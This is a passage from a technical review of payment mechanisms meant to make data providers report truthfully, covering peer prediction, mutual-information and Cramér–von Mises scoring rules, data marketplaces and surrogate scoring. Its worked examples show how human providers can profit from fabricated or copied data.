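Honesty is only a weak equilibrium, because a false dataset that leads to the same forecast earns the same amount. Chen and colleagues seek a stronger property, sensitivity, under which a provider loses money by submitting any dataset that would give the buyer a different posterior for $\theta$. A provider can still tell lies that leave the posterior unchanged, such as listing the flips in a different order, without losing money. If each provider's dataset leads to the right posterior, the combined data does too, so these lies don't affect the buyer's estimate of $\theta$. They could still mislead a buyer who later uses the data for another purpose.

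Sensitivity requires the peers to hold enough data. If the peer has flipped the coin only once, the payment depends only on the predicted probability of heads. This is two thirds whether the provider reports three heads and one tail or five heads and two tails, so a provider with the first dataset can invent three flips without lowering her expected pay. If the peer has flipped the coin at least twice, any change to her number of heads or tails lowers her expected pay. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if $\theta$ has $k$ possible values, each of which produces a different distribution of records, $k - 1$ records from the other providers are enough.

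They also conclude that for normally distributed data with a known variance, the payment may detect only changes in the number of records. The formula behind this conclusion leaves out the averages of the datasets. Suppose the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and two providers report one measurement each, $x$ and $y$. The payment is then

$$\tfrac12 \log \tfrac43 - \tfrac13\left(y - \tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac14 y^2.$$

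If the provider adds $k$ to her measurement, she loses $k^2/12$ on average, so the payment does penalise altered values.

### Payments without limits

Payments under the same formula can be extreme. An honest provider earns 0.144 on average. If one provider reports 20 and the other reports 0, the first scores about −33. If they agree to report 20, each scores about 67, and agreeing on larger numbers would earn them more. Chen and colleagues state that payments are bounded in this case too, but that result also relies on the formula without the averages.

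When $\theta$ has finitely many values, the score has an upper limit, the log of one over the smallest prior probability. It can still fall to minus infinity if one dataset rules out every value of $\theta$ that the other allows. Chen and colleagues pay nothing in that case. For all other datasets, they find a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $R$ for the score $s$, and pay

$$\text{provider's share of the budget} \times \frac{s - L}{R - L}.$$

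This keeps every payment between zero and the provider's share, but it can make the incentives weak. Suppose the buyer of coin flips has $100 for the provider and accepts up to 40 flips from her. Scores can then range from −5.71 to 1.05. A provider who flips the coin four times and reports honestly averages $87.30. One who submits an empty file gets $84.45, and one who invents a head and a tail averages $84.31. Most of the money goes toward keeping payments from falling below zero, and the provider earns less than three dollars more by reporting real flips than by submitting either of the other files.

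Chen and colleagues recognise that someone with no data can profit from this, especially by opening several accounts. They assume that the buyer can verify identities and that providers already have their data.

A buyer who collects fresh, independent datasets every day can also delay each payment by a day and compare a provider's data with the others' data from both the same day and the next. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable formula then keeps the scores bounded for any distribution, although the buyer must still be able to calculate the posteriors.

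### Knowing some of the other records

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires the datasets to be independent once $\theta$ is known. It also requires the provider to know nothing about the others' data beyond what her own dataset tells her. Side information can violate either condition.

Suppose the provider with three heads and one tail finds out that the peer's first flip was a tail. She now expects the peer to have one head and one tail with probability 4/7 and two tails with probability 3/7. Her expected score is −0.287 if she reports her dataset honestly, −0.046 if she adds one tail, and 0.241 if she adds five. The payment rewards her for predicting the peer's data, and she can now use the flip she learned about, as well as her estimate of the coin's bias, to predict them.

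Two hospitals that treated the same patient are in a similar position, even if neither spies on the other. Each knows that the other has the same record, so each can gain by copying that record and dropping others.

A provider can also know more about $\theta$ than her dataset shows. Suppose she has read a reliable account of four earlier flips, all tails. If she reports her dataset honestly, her expected score is −0.200, but she can raise it to 0.059 by adding four tails that she never observed. These rows contain real information, so they might improve the buyer's estimate. But if other providers have read the same account and also add the four tails, the buyer will count those flips several times.

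Chen and colleagues advise the buyer to choose the model carefully. She can include in $\theta$ everything that makes the datasets resemble one another, or stop collecting the fields that cause the extra resemblance. This can deal with a known common influence, such as a regional habit in recording diagnoses, but not with one the buyer hasn't thought of or with a provider who has seen a peer's file.

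### When collecting data costs money

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, consider a market in which provider $i$ pays $c_i$ per record and decides how many records to collect and what to submit. Each record is a draw from a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$ and unknown mean $\mu$. A broker sells the data to buyers and divides the revenue among the providers.

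Nobody has a prior for $\mu$, so the model needs another way to judge a strategy. If provider $i$ collects $n_i$ records and receives a payment $\pi_i$, her utility is

$$u_i = \inf_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_i - c_i n_i],$$

her expected profit at whichever value of $\mu$ is worst for her. Without this rule, a provider could do brilliantly by submitting the number 7 a thousand times, provided $\mu$ happened to be 7.

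Their first theorem shows that if every provider has a dominant strategy, then nobody collects any data. This holds for every payment rule.

To prove it, suppose all of a provider's peers collect nothing. They may submit invented figures, but those figures are unrelated to $\mu$. The provider plans to collect $n$ records at a cost of $c$ each and submit them, perhaps after altering them. Let $P(m)$ be her expected payment if the true mean is $m$. Her utility is then

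$$\inf_m P(m) - cn.$$

Suppose she picks any number $m'$, has a computer draw $n$ values from a normal distribution with mean $m'$, and submits those in the same way. Nobody can tell from her peers' figures that $m'$ is wrong, so she expects a payment of $P(m')$ whatever the true mean is. This is at least as high as the lowest value of $P$, and she has paid nothing for the data. Inventing the data is therefore strictly better than collecting it whenever $n$ is greater than zero. A dominant strategy must be a best reply to everything the others might do, including collecting nothing, so it can't involve collecting data.

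The theorem doesn't depend much on the worst-case utility. A provider with a prior for $\mu$ could draw $m'$ from that prior, invent the data, and expect the same payment as for real data.

The cost of collecting data is essential, however. A fixed fee and Kong's determinant rule both make honesty a best choice whatever other providers do, but only for providers who already have their data.

The problem remains when providers are rewarded with better estimates instead of money. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) study providers who pool their data, each wanting to keep the sum of its estimation error and collection costs low. They prove that in any scheme with dominant strategies, this sum is at least half of what each provider would face alone, however many take part. If 100 identical providers pooled their data honestly,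 the sum would fall to a tenth of what each would face alone.

### The price of a second collector

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's second theorem concerns the weaker standard of an equilibrium. Welfare, $W$, is the value that buyers get from the data minus the cost of collecting them. The theorem shows that in any equilibrium with truthful submissions,

$$W \leq \text{OPT} - (c_2 - c_1).$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per record of the cheapest and second-cheapest providers. OPT is the highest welfare possible if providers followed instructions, in which case the cheapest would collect all the data.

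The bound follows from the first proof. If a provider's peers collect nothing, its best choice is to collect nothing too, so an equilibrium can't have exactly one collector. The least expensive way to have two collectors is for the second-cheapest provider to collect a single record. Suppose the ideal amount is 100 records and the two providers' costs are $1 and $5 per record. The cheapest provider collects 99 records and the other collects one, which costs $104 in total instead of the $100 it would cost if the cheapest provider collected them all.

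Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also construct a mechanism that reaches this bound. Provider $i$ receives a fixed amount if she submits the required number of records, $N_i$, and loses

$$\frac{c_i N_i^2}{\sigma^2}\,(\bar x_1 - \bar x_2)^2,$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the averages of the two datasets. If she collects $n$ records and submits their true average, her costs and expected penalty add up to $c_i(n + N_i^2/n)$, plus an amount she can't change. This is lowest when $n = N_i$.

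If the cheapest provider in the example collected only 50 records and padded her file to 99 rows without changing the average, she would save $49, but her expected penalty would rise by $97. Adding a tenth of a standard deviation to every record would cost her $98 on average.

The welfare loss is small, but the payments vary enormously. The provider with the lowest cost spends $99 on records, and the broker compares her average with a single draw. Her penalty averages $9,900, with a standard deviation of about $14,000. The fixed payment offsets the average penalty, but she still ends up owing the broker money about three times in ten unless her share of the profits runs to thousands of dollars. Providers in the model accept this because they care only about expected profit. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy note that the payments vary less if several providers tie for the lowest cost and divide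 the work equally.

Worst-case utility matters more for this mechanism than for the first theorem. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the second provider's only record is 4, but she believes that $\mu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. She then expects the other provider's average to be about 2. Reporting 2 instead of 4 lowers her expected penalty by $20. A provider who considers only the worst case won't do this, because moving her report towards 0 would greatly increase her penalty if $\mu$ were very large. The positive result therefore relies on providers having no side information about the mean, or not using it.

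### Results that limit the data or the lies

The marketplace mechanism doesn't restrict how providers can lie, but it covers only normally distributed data with a known variance. Its payments depend on the number of records and their average, so a provider with 99 records can replace each one with their average without changing her payment. This doesn't harm buyers who want only the mean. For models with more unknown parameters, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy expect the second provider to need more than one record.

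The mutual-information payment covers more distributions, but the buyer must be able to calculate the posteriors, which is hard for data such as photographs. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) tests ways of estimating mutual information between sets of images by measuring how well each method ranks 2,000 pairs of datasets built to have known mutual information. A method could rank the pairs well and still give providers poor incentives. In the coin example, copying every flip cost only 0.006, so even a small estimation error could make copying profitable. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues' Cramér–von Mises rule can be used without a prior, but it then guarantees only approximate truthfulness.

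Other positive results limit what a dishonest provider can do. According to Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, a 2015 model by Cummings and co-authors lets providers add noise to their data but not bias. Clinton, Chen and colleagues point out that Dorner and co-authors let competing providers alter their data only through two numbers. Two numbers may be enough to describe a provider who adds the same constant to every record, but not one who decides record by record what to keep, copy or invent. A provider who has seen part of a peer's file needs to make those record-by-record choices to exploit it.

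*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes a different kind of assumption in studying federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. A server often rewards each organisation according to its Shapley value, which averages how much its data improve the model when added to every possible combination of the other organisations' data.

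To calculate each organisation's Shapley value, the server has the organisations retrain the model on many subsets of the data. An organisation can cheat by using more data than it should when a better model would raise its reward, and deliberately bad data when a better model would lower its reward. In experiments with three organisations, this multiplied the cheating organisation's Shapley value by 2.1 to 3.1.

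Zheng, Cai and colleagues propose an alternative, Truth-Shapley, which bases each organisation's total reward only on models trained on complete datasets, so an organisation never gains from making a model worse. They prove that an organisation maximises its expected reward by submitting its real dataset, provided it believes that this dataset would produce a better-scoring model than any other it could submit. This assumption excludes many of the cases a buyer would worry about, such as an organisation that expects to score higher by dropping awkward records or adding invented ones.

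Truth-Shapley resisted every attack in the experiments, but the simulated cheaters could only use their full dataset instead of part of it or spoil their data. Neither attack can raise an organisation's reward under Truth-Shapley, so the experiments didn't test the assumption. The server must also be able to score every model, typically on a validation set, which the buyers in the other settings don't have.

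## How do mechanisms reach approximate truthfulness?

Many exact rules require information the designer rarely has, such as the prior, a table of which answers tend to occur together, or the providers' error rates. Designs that guarantee only ε-truthfulness usually start from such a rule and replace the missing quantity with an estimate from the reports. A provider can then gain from lying only to the extent that the estimate is off, so the estimation error determines ε.

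### Predicting where other records fall

Clinton and colleagues want a payment rule for datasets that makes honesty an equilibrium and always raises a provider's expected pay for one more real record. A fixed fee easily achieves the first property alone, and payment by volume easily achieves the second. One way to seek both is to base payments on a two-sample test, which checks whether a provider's data and everyone else's come from the same distribution. But several common tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the t-test, are not provably truthful when used as payments.

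Their first mechanism is exactly truthful but needs a prior over the possible distributions. Suppose each record is one number, such as a blood pressure reading. For each provider $i$, the buyer does the following:

1. She picks one record $T$ at random from the other providers' data. The rest of their data is $Z$.
2. She finds $F_Z(T)$, the share of the records in $Z$ that are no higher than $T$.
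3. She treats the provider's file $Y_i$ as genuine and works out what share she should have expected, given the prior, $Y_i$ and $T$.
4. She charges the provider the squared difference,

$$L_i = \big(\mathbb{E}[F_Z(T) \mid Y_i, T] - F_Z(T)\big)^2.$$

The Cramér–von Mises test, from which the mechanism takes its name, also adds up squared differences between shares of this kind.

The proof of truthfulness resembles the one for the Brier score. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the unknown quantity given everything one knows. If the provider submits her real records, the buyer makes that guess on her behalf. If she submits a false file, the buyer makes some other guess based on the same knowledge, and its expected squared error can't be smaller. An extra real record lowers the expected squared error by the average squared change it makes to the guess, so it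 helps unless further data would never change the guess, for example because everyone already knows the distribution.

Because the loss $L_i$ always lies between 0 and 1, a buyer with budget $B$ and $m$ providers can pay provider $i$ $\frac{B}{m}(1 - L_i)$. No payment is negative, the total never exceeds the budget, and she doesn't have to cap file sizes as she did with the mutual-information payment.

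The incentive can still be weak. Take the coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, record heads as 1 and tails as 0, and suppose that the other providers have flipped it very many times. With $100 at stake, a provider who flips the coin four times and reports honestly averages $98.81. A provider who submits an empty file averages $97.22, and one who invents a head and a tail averages $97.00. The honest provider therefore averages $1.59 more than the one who submits an empty file, compared with $2.85 more in the earlier example.

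When records are not single numbers, the buyer chooses feature maps, which are functions that turn each record into a number. A feature might be one column of a table or one of the hundreds of numbers a neural network uses to summarise an image. The buyer calculates a loss for each feature and charges the average, and the same proof applies to each feature.

### Doing without the prior

Nobody has a convincing prior over all the distributions that photographs or sentences might come from, and even with one the calculation could be too slow. The prior-free version replaces the buyer's best guess with a simple count:

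1. The buyer divides the other providers' records into a single record $T$, a comparison sample $Z$ and an optional supplement $W$.
2. She adds $W$ to the provider's file $Y_i$.
3. For each feature, she finds the share of the combined file that is no higher than $T$, and the same share for $Z$.
4. She squares the difference and averages over the features.

With one feature, the loss is

$$L_i = \big(F_{(Y_i, W)}(T) - F_Z(T)\big)^2.$$

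Honesty is now only approximately best, because the count in a provider's own file isn't quite the best available guess. By chance, 500 honest readings may include too many high ones, and a provider who suspects this could lower her expected loss by deleting a few. Clinton and colleagues prove that if she really has $|X|$ records, no such manipulation gains her more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac14\left(\frac{1}{|X| + |W|} + \frac{1}{|Z|}\right).$$

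The proof needs only two facts. First, an honest provider's expected loss is at most ε. If a share $u$ of the whole population lies at or below $T$, the same share in an honest sample of $n$ records has variance $u(1-u)/n$, which is at most $1/(4n)$, and the variances of the two samples add. Second, the loss is a squared difference, so no lie can bring it below zero.

This argument covers every kind of manipulation because it makes no assumption about the form of the lie. The limit it sets on a provider's gain can also be lowered. When the features vary continuously, even a provider who predicted the population share perfectly would lose $1/(6|Z|)$ on average, because $Z$ is itself a random sample. Clinton and colleagues use this loss to lower the limit to $1/(6(|X| + |W|))$.

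Suppose 100 providers hold 500 records each, so that for any one provider, the others hold 49,500. Clinton and colleagues suggest choosing $W$ so that the two samples are about the same size, which here means moving roughly 24,500 records into $W$. The last two rows of the table assume a continuous feature.

| | Without $W$ | With 24,500 records in $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the provider's file plus $W$ | 500 | 25,000 |
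| Size of $Z$ | 49,499 | 24,999 |
| ε | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| Expected loss from honesty | 0.00034 | 0.000013 |
| Extra loss from submitting one very low value 500 times | 0.33 | 0.00013 |

The supplement makes ε 25 times smaller, but it also reduces the provider's own records to 2 per cent of the combined file. The provider then loses 2,500 times less by telling the crude lie in the last row. That loss is about 660 times ε without $W$, and less than seven times the smaller ε with $W$. A smaller ε therefore doesn't mean the provider has a stronger reason to be honest.

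The scale of the payments matters too. Without $W$, a 501st real record lowers the expected loss by only about 0.0000007. If each record costs a cent to collect, the buyer has to charge around $15,000 per unit of loss to make that record worth collecting. An honest provider then pays about $5 on average, which the buyer can return as a fixed fee. But ε grows by the same factor, to about $7.60, so the general bound alone can't rule out a lie that gains the provider more than the $5 it costs to collect 500 records.

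Some lies do not increase the loss. Without $W$, a provider can submit every record twice because this leaves every share unchanged. If the features are the columns of a table, a hospital can also shuffle each column separately, pairing one patient's age with another's blood pressure. Each column keeps its distribution, so the loss stays the same, but the relation between age and blood pressure is destroyed. The buyer could add features that combine columns, but she would have to think of the right combinations. Clinton and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of features is universally best.

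The bound also assumes that all honest records come from the same distribution. A hospital with unusually old patients would lose money by reporting them accurately.

### Which lies the experiments tested

The first experiments used simulated data and the exact version of the mechanism. In one, a provider with records of coin flips padded her file, either with flips of a fair coin or with flips that matched the rate of heads in her real data. Both kinds of padding raised her loss under the mechanism, but each of three simpler comparisons (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the ordinary Cramér–von Mises test and the difference between averages) rewarded at least one of them. The result for the difference between averages matters because the market for estimating a normal mean, described in the previous section, relies on that comparison. In the other simulation, a provider with normally distributed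 data inserted invented points between real ones, and only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rewarded her.

In their text experiment, Clinton and colleagues used the prior-free version without $W$. The records were questions about Wikipedia articles, written by crowd workers. A dishonest provider gave her questions to a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, asked for more in the same style, and submitted as many invented questions as real ones. Another language model, DistilBERT, represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and these were the features. The image experiment was similar but used photographs of flowers, a small image generator and 384 features.

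| Real records held by the provider | Average loss if honest | Average loss with as many fabricated records added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 questions | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 images | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

Fabrication raised the loss every time, but with 500 questions it did so by 0.0008, not much more than the ε of 0.0005. If a provider's maximum payment were $100, fabricating would lose her about eight cents. With the balanced supplement from the earlier table, the same fabrication would raise the loss by only about 0.000001, roughly a fifteenth of the corresponding ε.

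The real-data experiments tested only one lie, doubling the file with machine-generated records. No provider dropped awkward records, altered real ones or smoothed out chance variation, the kind of lie that ε allows for. The three simpler methods used for comparison also detected the fabrication in every case, so these experiments don't show that the new mechanism works better. The fabricated records may also have been easy to spot. One generated question asked whether it was true that the first computer bug was an actual insect, which is not how people usually write questions about a paragraph in front of them. A better generator would produce records closer to the real distribution and reduce the penalty.

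### Learning which answers go together

A designer who wants to use the Correlated Agreement rule but doesn't know which entries of $\Delta$ are positive can estimate their signs from the reports. In the version that Shnayder and colleagues propose, two providers complete many tasks, which the designer splits at random into halves A and B. She uses the reports on B to estimate the sign of each entry of $\Delta$, and scores the reports on A with the resulting table of ones and zeros. Then she swaps the halves and repeats the process, so she never scores a report with a table estimated from that same report.

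Providers might still misreport on every task to obtain a more generous table. To rule this out, Shnayder and colleagues suppose that providers can choose the table as well as their strategies. Even then, no table of ones and zeros pays them more on average than honesty earns under the correct table, by the same argument as for the original rule. Honest providers fall short of this amount only when the estimate gets some signs wrong, and this shortfall is ε.

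Mistakes in the estimate tend to have little effect on pay, because the designer is most likely to get a sign wrong when the entry is close to zero. If two grades occur together 0.001 more often than chance, treating them as unrelated costs honest graders 0.001 per scored task. Once the designer gets every sign right, the learned rule is identical to the exact one.

The resulting guarantee is ε-informed truthfulness. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no combination of strategies pays more than ε above honesty, and ignoring the signal pays strictly less than honesty. This goes further than the definition of ε-truthful reporting, which considers one liar among honest providers. With $n$ possible signals, a number of tasks on the order of

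$$\frac{n^3 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. To halve ε, the designer needs about four times as many tasks. Going from two possible grades to five multiplies the requirement by about 16.

### Providers who judge differently

Learned Correlated Agreement assumes that every pair of providers is related in the same way. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes an online course in which some students grade accurately, some give only the top and bottom grades, and a few contrarians reverse the scale. An A from a contrarian then corresponds to an E from an accurate grader, so the score table should count the two as a match.

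Agarwal and colleagues sort providers into clusters by how they report, and estimate one $\Delta$ for each pair of clusters. The designer could in principle estimate a separate $\Delta$ for each pair of providers, but 1,000 students form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would need many essays in common. With ten clusters, the designer needs only 55 estimates, counting each cluster paired with itself.

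Two errors now add up to $\varepsilon$. The clustering error $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest distance between the $\Delta$ for a pair of providers and the average $\Delta$ for their clusters, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The learning error $\varepsilon_2$ is the largest distance between a cluster average and the designer's estimate of it. The mechanism is $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$-informed truthful as long as every honest provider earns more than $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ on average. Without that condition, a provider who never read the essays might earn as much as one who did.

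The bound based on clustering error can be far larger than the real incentive to lie. In an example with two signals, the entries of $\Delta$ between members of different clusters are 0.15 in size for some pairs and 0.05 for others. The cluster average is 0.10, so every entry is off by 0.05 and the clustering error is 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.233 that each honest provider earns. Yet nobody can gain by lying, because the average has the right sign for every pair and the score table depends only on signs.

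The learning error falls as reports accumulate. The clustering error depends on how much the members of a cluster differ, which more reports from them can't change. Only using more clusters can reduce it, and that requires more data.

The designer also faces a trade-off in how she learns the averages. If she assumes nothing about how signals arise, part of the learning error also depends on the quality of the clustering and never disappears. She can remove that part by using Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, in which each task has a hidden true answer and providers make independent mistakes about it. But the number of reports in the theorem then grows with the seventh power of the number of possible signals, instead of the second.

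Agarwal and colleagues measured the clustering error on eight collections of crowdsourced labels, for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and judging whether a website infringed copyright. Each collection had between 10 and 766 workers. When the number of clusters was 15 per cent of the number of workers, the average worker could gain less than 20 per cent of her expected pay by lying, and less than 5 per cent of the maximum pay. These figures are upper limits calculated from existing labels, not observations of paid workers, and they assume no learning error. A gain of a fifth of expected pay would be a large incentive to lie, although the true figure may be much lower.

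The model includes an explicit assumption that providers use only their signals to decide what to report. Providers also must not know which tasks they share with whom, or they might use the tasks' identifiers to coordinate their reports.

### Scoring against a noisy stand-in for the truth

A different approach is to repair the scoring rule. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) starts with a buyer who has an unreliable substitute for the truth and knows its error rates. Let $x$ be 1 if the item is good and 0 if not, and let $z$ be the substitute. For a good item, $z$ is 0 with probability $e_1$, and for a bad item, $z$ is 1 with probability $e_0$.

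Scoring a forecast directly against $z$ would reward providers for predicting $z$, mistakes included. A surrogate scoring rule removes this bias. For any report $q$ and any ordinary scoring rule $S$, the buyer needs two payments, $\varphi(q,1)$ and $\varphi(q,0)$, whose average over the mistakes in $z$ equals the score against the truth:

$$(1-e_1)\,\varphi(q,1) + e_1\,\varphi(q,0) = S(q,1),$$
$$e_0\,\varphi(q,1) + (1-e_0)\,\varphi(q,0) = S(q,0).$$

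Solving them gives

$$\varphi(q,1) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1) - e_1\,S(q,0)}{1 - e_0 - e_1},$$

and $\varphi(q,0)$ follows by exchanging the roles of 0 and 1.

In the running example, another provider's inspection can serve as $z$, with both error rates equal to 0.2. Suppose a provider sees *g* and reports her true belief of 0.941 under the Brier score. She receives 1.29 if the other provider saw *g* and −0.18 if the other provider saw *b*. Her expected payment is 0.945, the same as if the buyer could test the item. Less reliable substitutes preserve this average but make the payments more extreme. With error rates of 0.45, she receives 4.97 or −3.86. If the error rates add up to one, $z$ carries no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

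A buyer with no such substitute can use a peer's report, but she has to estimate its error rates, and mistakes in the estimate give providers a reason to lie. If she believes the error rates are 0.25 when they are 0.2, the best lie for a provider who saw *g* is to claim certainty, which gains about 0.007. If her estimate is 0.21, the best lie gains about 0.0002. Under the Brier score, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the estimation error.

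Liu and Chen have three providers report on each item to make the estimation possible. In the running example, one honest provider reports *g* with probability 0.68, two both report it with probability 0.52, and all three report it with probability 0.411. These three frequencies determine the three unknowns (the share of good items and the two error rates), except that the same frequencies could arise if everyone had swapped the labels. The designer therefore needs one more bit of information about the truth, such as whether most items are good.

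With enough tasks and providers, the resulting mechanism makes honesty a provider's best choice even if the others lie, as long as each provider uses the same strategy for every task. Dishonest peers have higher error rates, and the formula corrects for those rates. If they swap the labels, the denominator becomes negative, which in effect swaps the labels back.

Two tasks per provider can be enough when there are many providers. But the question must have only two possible true answers, each provider's error rates must be the same across tasks, and the providers' mistakes must be independent once the truth is fixed, which rules out a shared cue. Liu and Chen tested the method on seven collections of human judgements and on data from a forecasting competition. The method did not use the correct answers, but it ranked reports in much the same order as ordinary scoring rules that did, and it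 closely approximated the forecasters' true average Brier scores.

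## Does approximate truthfulness survive side information?

A guarantee of approximate truthfulness limits how much a provider can gain by lying, but not how often she lies or how much the buyer loses when she does. Side information can make lying profitable even when the guarantee still holds, and sometimes it breaks the guarantee.

The provider in the running example inspects an item and also reads an independent assessment that is right 80 per cent of the time. Under the original peer-prediction rule, she gains by lying when she sees *b* and the assessment is favourable. This happens for 16 per cent of items, which is half of the items for which she sees *b*. Each lie gains her 0.025, so her average gain over all items is 0.16 × 0.025 = 0.004. Her honest pay averages 0.798, so a designer could correctly call the rule ε-truthful with an ε of half a per cent of pay.

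The buyer loses far more than half a per cent of what she wanted. After a favourable assessment, which 68 per cent of items get, the provider reports *g* regardless of what she saw. The reports now match the truth 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, because they combine two opinions, but the buyer doesn't get the independent inspection she paid for on about two thirds of the items.

### When does the provider choose her lie?

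The size of ε depends on what the provider knows when she chooses her lie. Mechanism design, the study of rules for self-interested participants, has several versions of approximate truthfulness that differ in what they assume she knows then.

An ex-ante guarantee covers lies an agent chooses before seeing anything. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019), such a lie means making the same report in every case. An ex-interim guarantee covers lies an agent chooses after seeing her signal, of which there are many more. By the formulas in *Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* (2023), an agent with five possible signals has 5 ex-ante strategies and 3,125 ex-interim ones. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) uses a more demanding guarantee, which averages the gains of an agent who also knows everyone else's private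 information.

These definitions give very different results for the provider with the second opinion.

| How the provider chooses her lie | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| She picks one report in advance and uses it for every item | 0 |
| She picks a report in advance for each combination of signal and assessment | 0.004 on average |
| She has seen *b* and a favourable assessment | 0.025 |
| She has also seen her peer's report | 0.085 on average |

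The first figure is zero because always reporting *g* earns 0.775 and always reporting *b* earns 0.750, both less than honest reporting earns. The last figure does not result from the assessment, since even in the original example, where the rule is strictly truthful, a provider who could see her peer's report would gain 0.085 on average by copying it.

A provider decides what to report after reading the assessment, so the 0.025 figure is the best guide to whether she will lie. The 0.004 figure measures the assessment's value to someone who will inspect every item anyway.

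### ε against the cost of effort

Approximate truthfulness limits an agent's gain from lying to ε, which means little unless the scale of the payments is fixed. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) restricts every agent's utility to between 0 and 1 for this reason. Doubling an agent's utilities doubles her gain from any lie, so if utilities had no limit, only an exactly truthful mechanism could meet the definition for any ε.

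A buyer of data sets the scale of the payments, and she may have to set it high to cover the cost of effort. Shnayder and colleagues suggest scaling up the payments according to the highest cost a provider might face. This raises the gain from lying by the same factor, so ε should be compared with the gain from honest effort. In the running example, inspecting an item and reporting honestly earns 0.022 more than always reporting *g*, while the lie gains 0.025 once the provider has seen *b* and a favourable assessment. Covering a ten-cent inspection takes at least $4.46 per unit of score. At that rate, the lie is worth 11 cents when the opportunity arises and 1.8 cents on average.

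These figures compare reports from a provider who has already inspected the item, but a provider with the assessment can also skip the inspection and copy the assessment. She then averages 0.798, the same as an honest inspector, and saves the ten cents. Higher payments don't fully solve this problem. After a favourable assessment, her best report is *g* whatever she sees, so inspecting those items never raises her pay, however much the buyer offers per unit of score.

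### What ε allows under the Cramér–von Mises rule

Clinton and colleagues prove that their prior-free Cramér–von Mises rule is approximately truthful, with an ε that is an upper bound on an honest provider's own expected loss. A lie can at most remove that loss, so ε is large enough to cover the gain from even the best lie. The guarantee therefore holds even for a provider who knows the distribution of honest records or has seen the others' files, as long as all honest records come from the same distribution.

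The guarantee looks much weaker next to the reward for collecting data. Suppose the feature varies continuously and the buyer doesn't supplement the provider's file. Chance variation in a file of $n$ real records then costs the provider $1/(6n)$ on average. One more real record reduces this cost by

$$\frac{1}{6n} - \frac{1}{6(n+1)} = \frac{1}{6n(n+1)}.$$

A lie that removed the whole cost would therefore gain $n+1$ times as much as adding one more real record. As $n$ grows, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the reward for another record shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$.

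If each record costs $c$ to collect, the buyer must charge $6n(n+1)c$ per unit of loss to make the last record worth collecting. The same lie then gains $(n+1)c$, slightly more than the cost of collecting the entire file. For 500 records at a cent each, the gain is $5.01. Larger samples don't help, because the payments have to grow faster than ε shrinks.

Supplementing the file with the 24,500 extra records from the earlier example makes this worse, because the buyer would have to charge about $37.5 million per unit of loss to make the last real record worth a cent. At that scale, a lie that removed the chance variation in the combined file would gain $250. A provider limited to 500 rows would gain at most about $5 by inventing them, but one who could submit a million invented rows would gain nearly the full $250.

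Clinton and colleagues also design a market that pays providers to collect data, using the exact version of their rule. The market requires that each provider's share of the data's value, multiplied by the reduction in loss from one more record, be at least the cost of that record. If the buyer used the prior-free rule instead, with 100 providers holding 500 records each, data that cost $500 to collect would have to be worth about $1.5 million to her.

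### Inventing data from a known distribution

A provider who knows the distribution can come very close to the largest gain that ε allows. Suppose the records are blood pressure readings and a published health survey gives their distribution. She collects nothing and invents 500 readings at evenly spaced percentiles of that distribution (0.1, 0.3, and so on up to 99.9).

The invented file represents the population better than a real one. In an honest sample of 500, the share of readings below the population's midpoint typically misses one half by about two percentage points, just by chance. In the invented file, no share is ever off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With $m$ evenly spaced readings, the error at a randomly chosen point is equally likely to be anything from $-1/(2m)$ to $1/(2m)$, so the expected loss is

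$$\frac{1}{12m^2} + \frac{1}{6|Z|},$$

where the second term comes from chance variation in the comparison sample $Z$. The next table assumes that 99 other providers have submitted 500 honest records each.

| File submitted | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 500 real readings | 0.000337 |
| 500 invented readings, evenly spaced | 0.000004 |
| 50 invented readings, evenly spaced | 0.000037 |
| 16 invented readings, evenly spaced | 0.000329 |

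The 500 invented readings remove 99 per cent of the loss. The gain of 0.00033 is still below the general ε of 0.0005, so the guarantee holds. Sixteen invented readings are enough to do slightly better than 500 real ones. In general, about $\sqrt{n/2}$ evenly spaced invented readings match $n$ real ones.

A provider can also gain from much vaguer knowledge. Suppose she has 500 real readings and knows only that the population follows a normal curve. She can estimate the curve's centre and width from her own data and submit 500 evenly spaced readings from it. This lowers her expected loss by about 35 per cent, to 0.00022. The buyer still gets a good estimate of the average, but none of the submitted readings come from real patients.

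The exact version of the rule doesn't prevent this either. Its proof assumes that the provider knows nothing about the distribution beyond her own records and the buyer's prior. A provider who knows more can submit a large invented file that moves the buyer's calculated guess towards the truth.

How easy this is depends on the data. If the data is a table of numbers and the buyer's features are its columns, the provider can invent each column separately. If the data is sentences scored on 768 features, she would have to write text that gives all 768 features nearly the right distributions, which is much harder.

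### Gains that more data can't reduce

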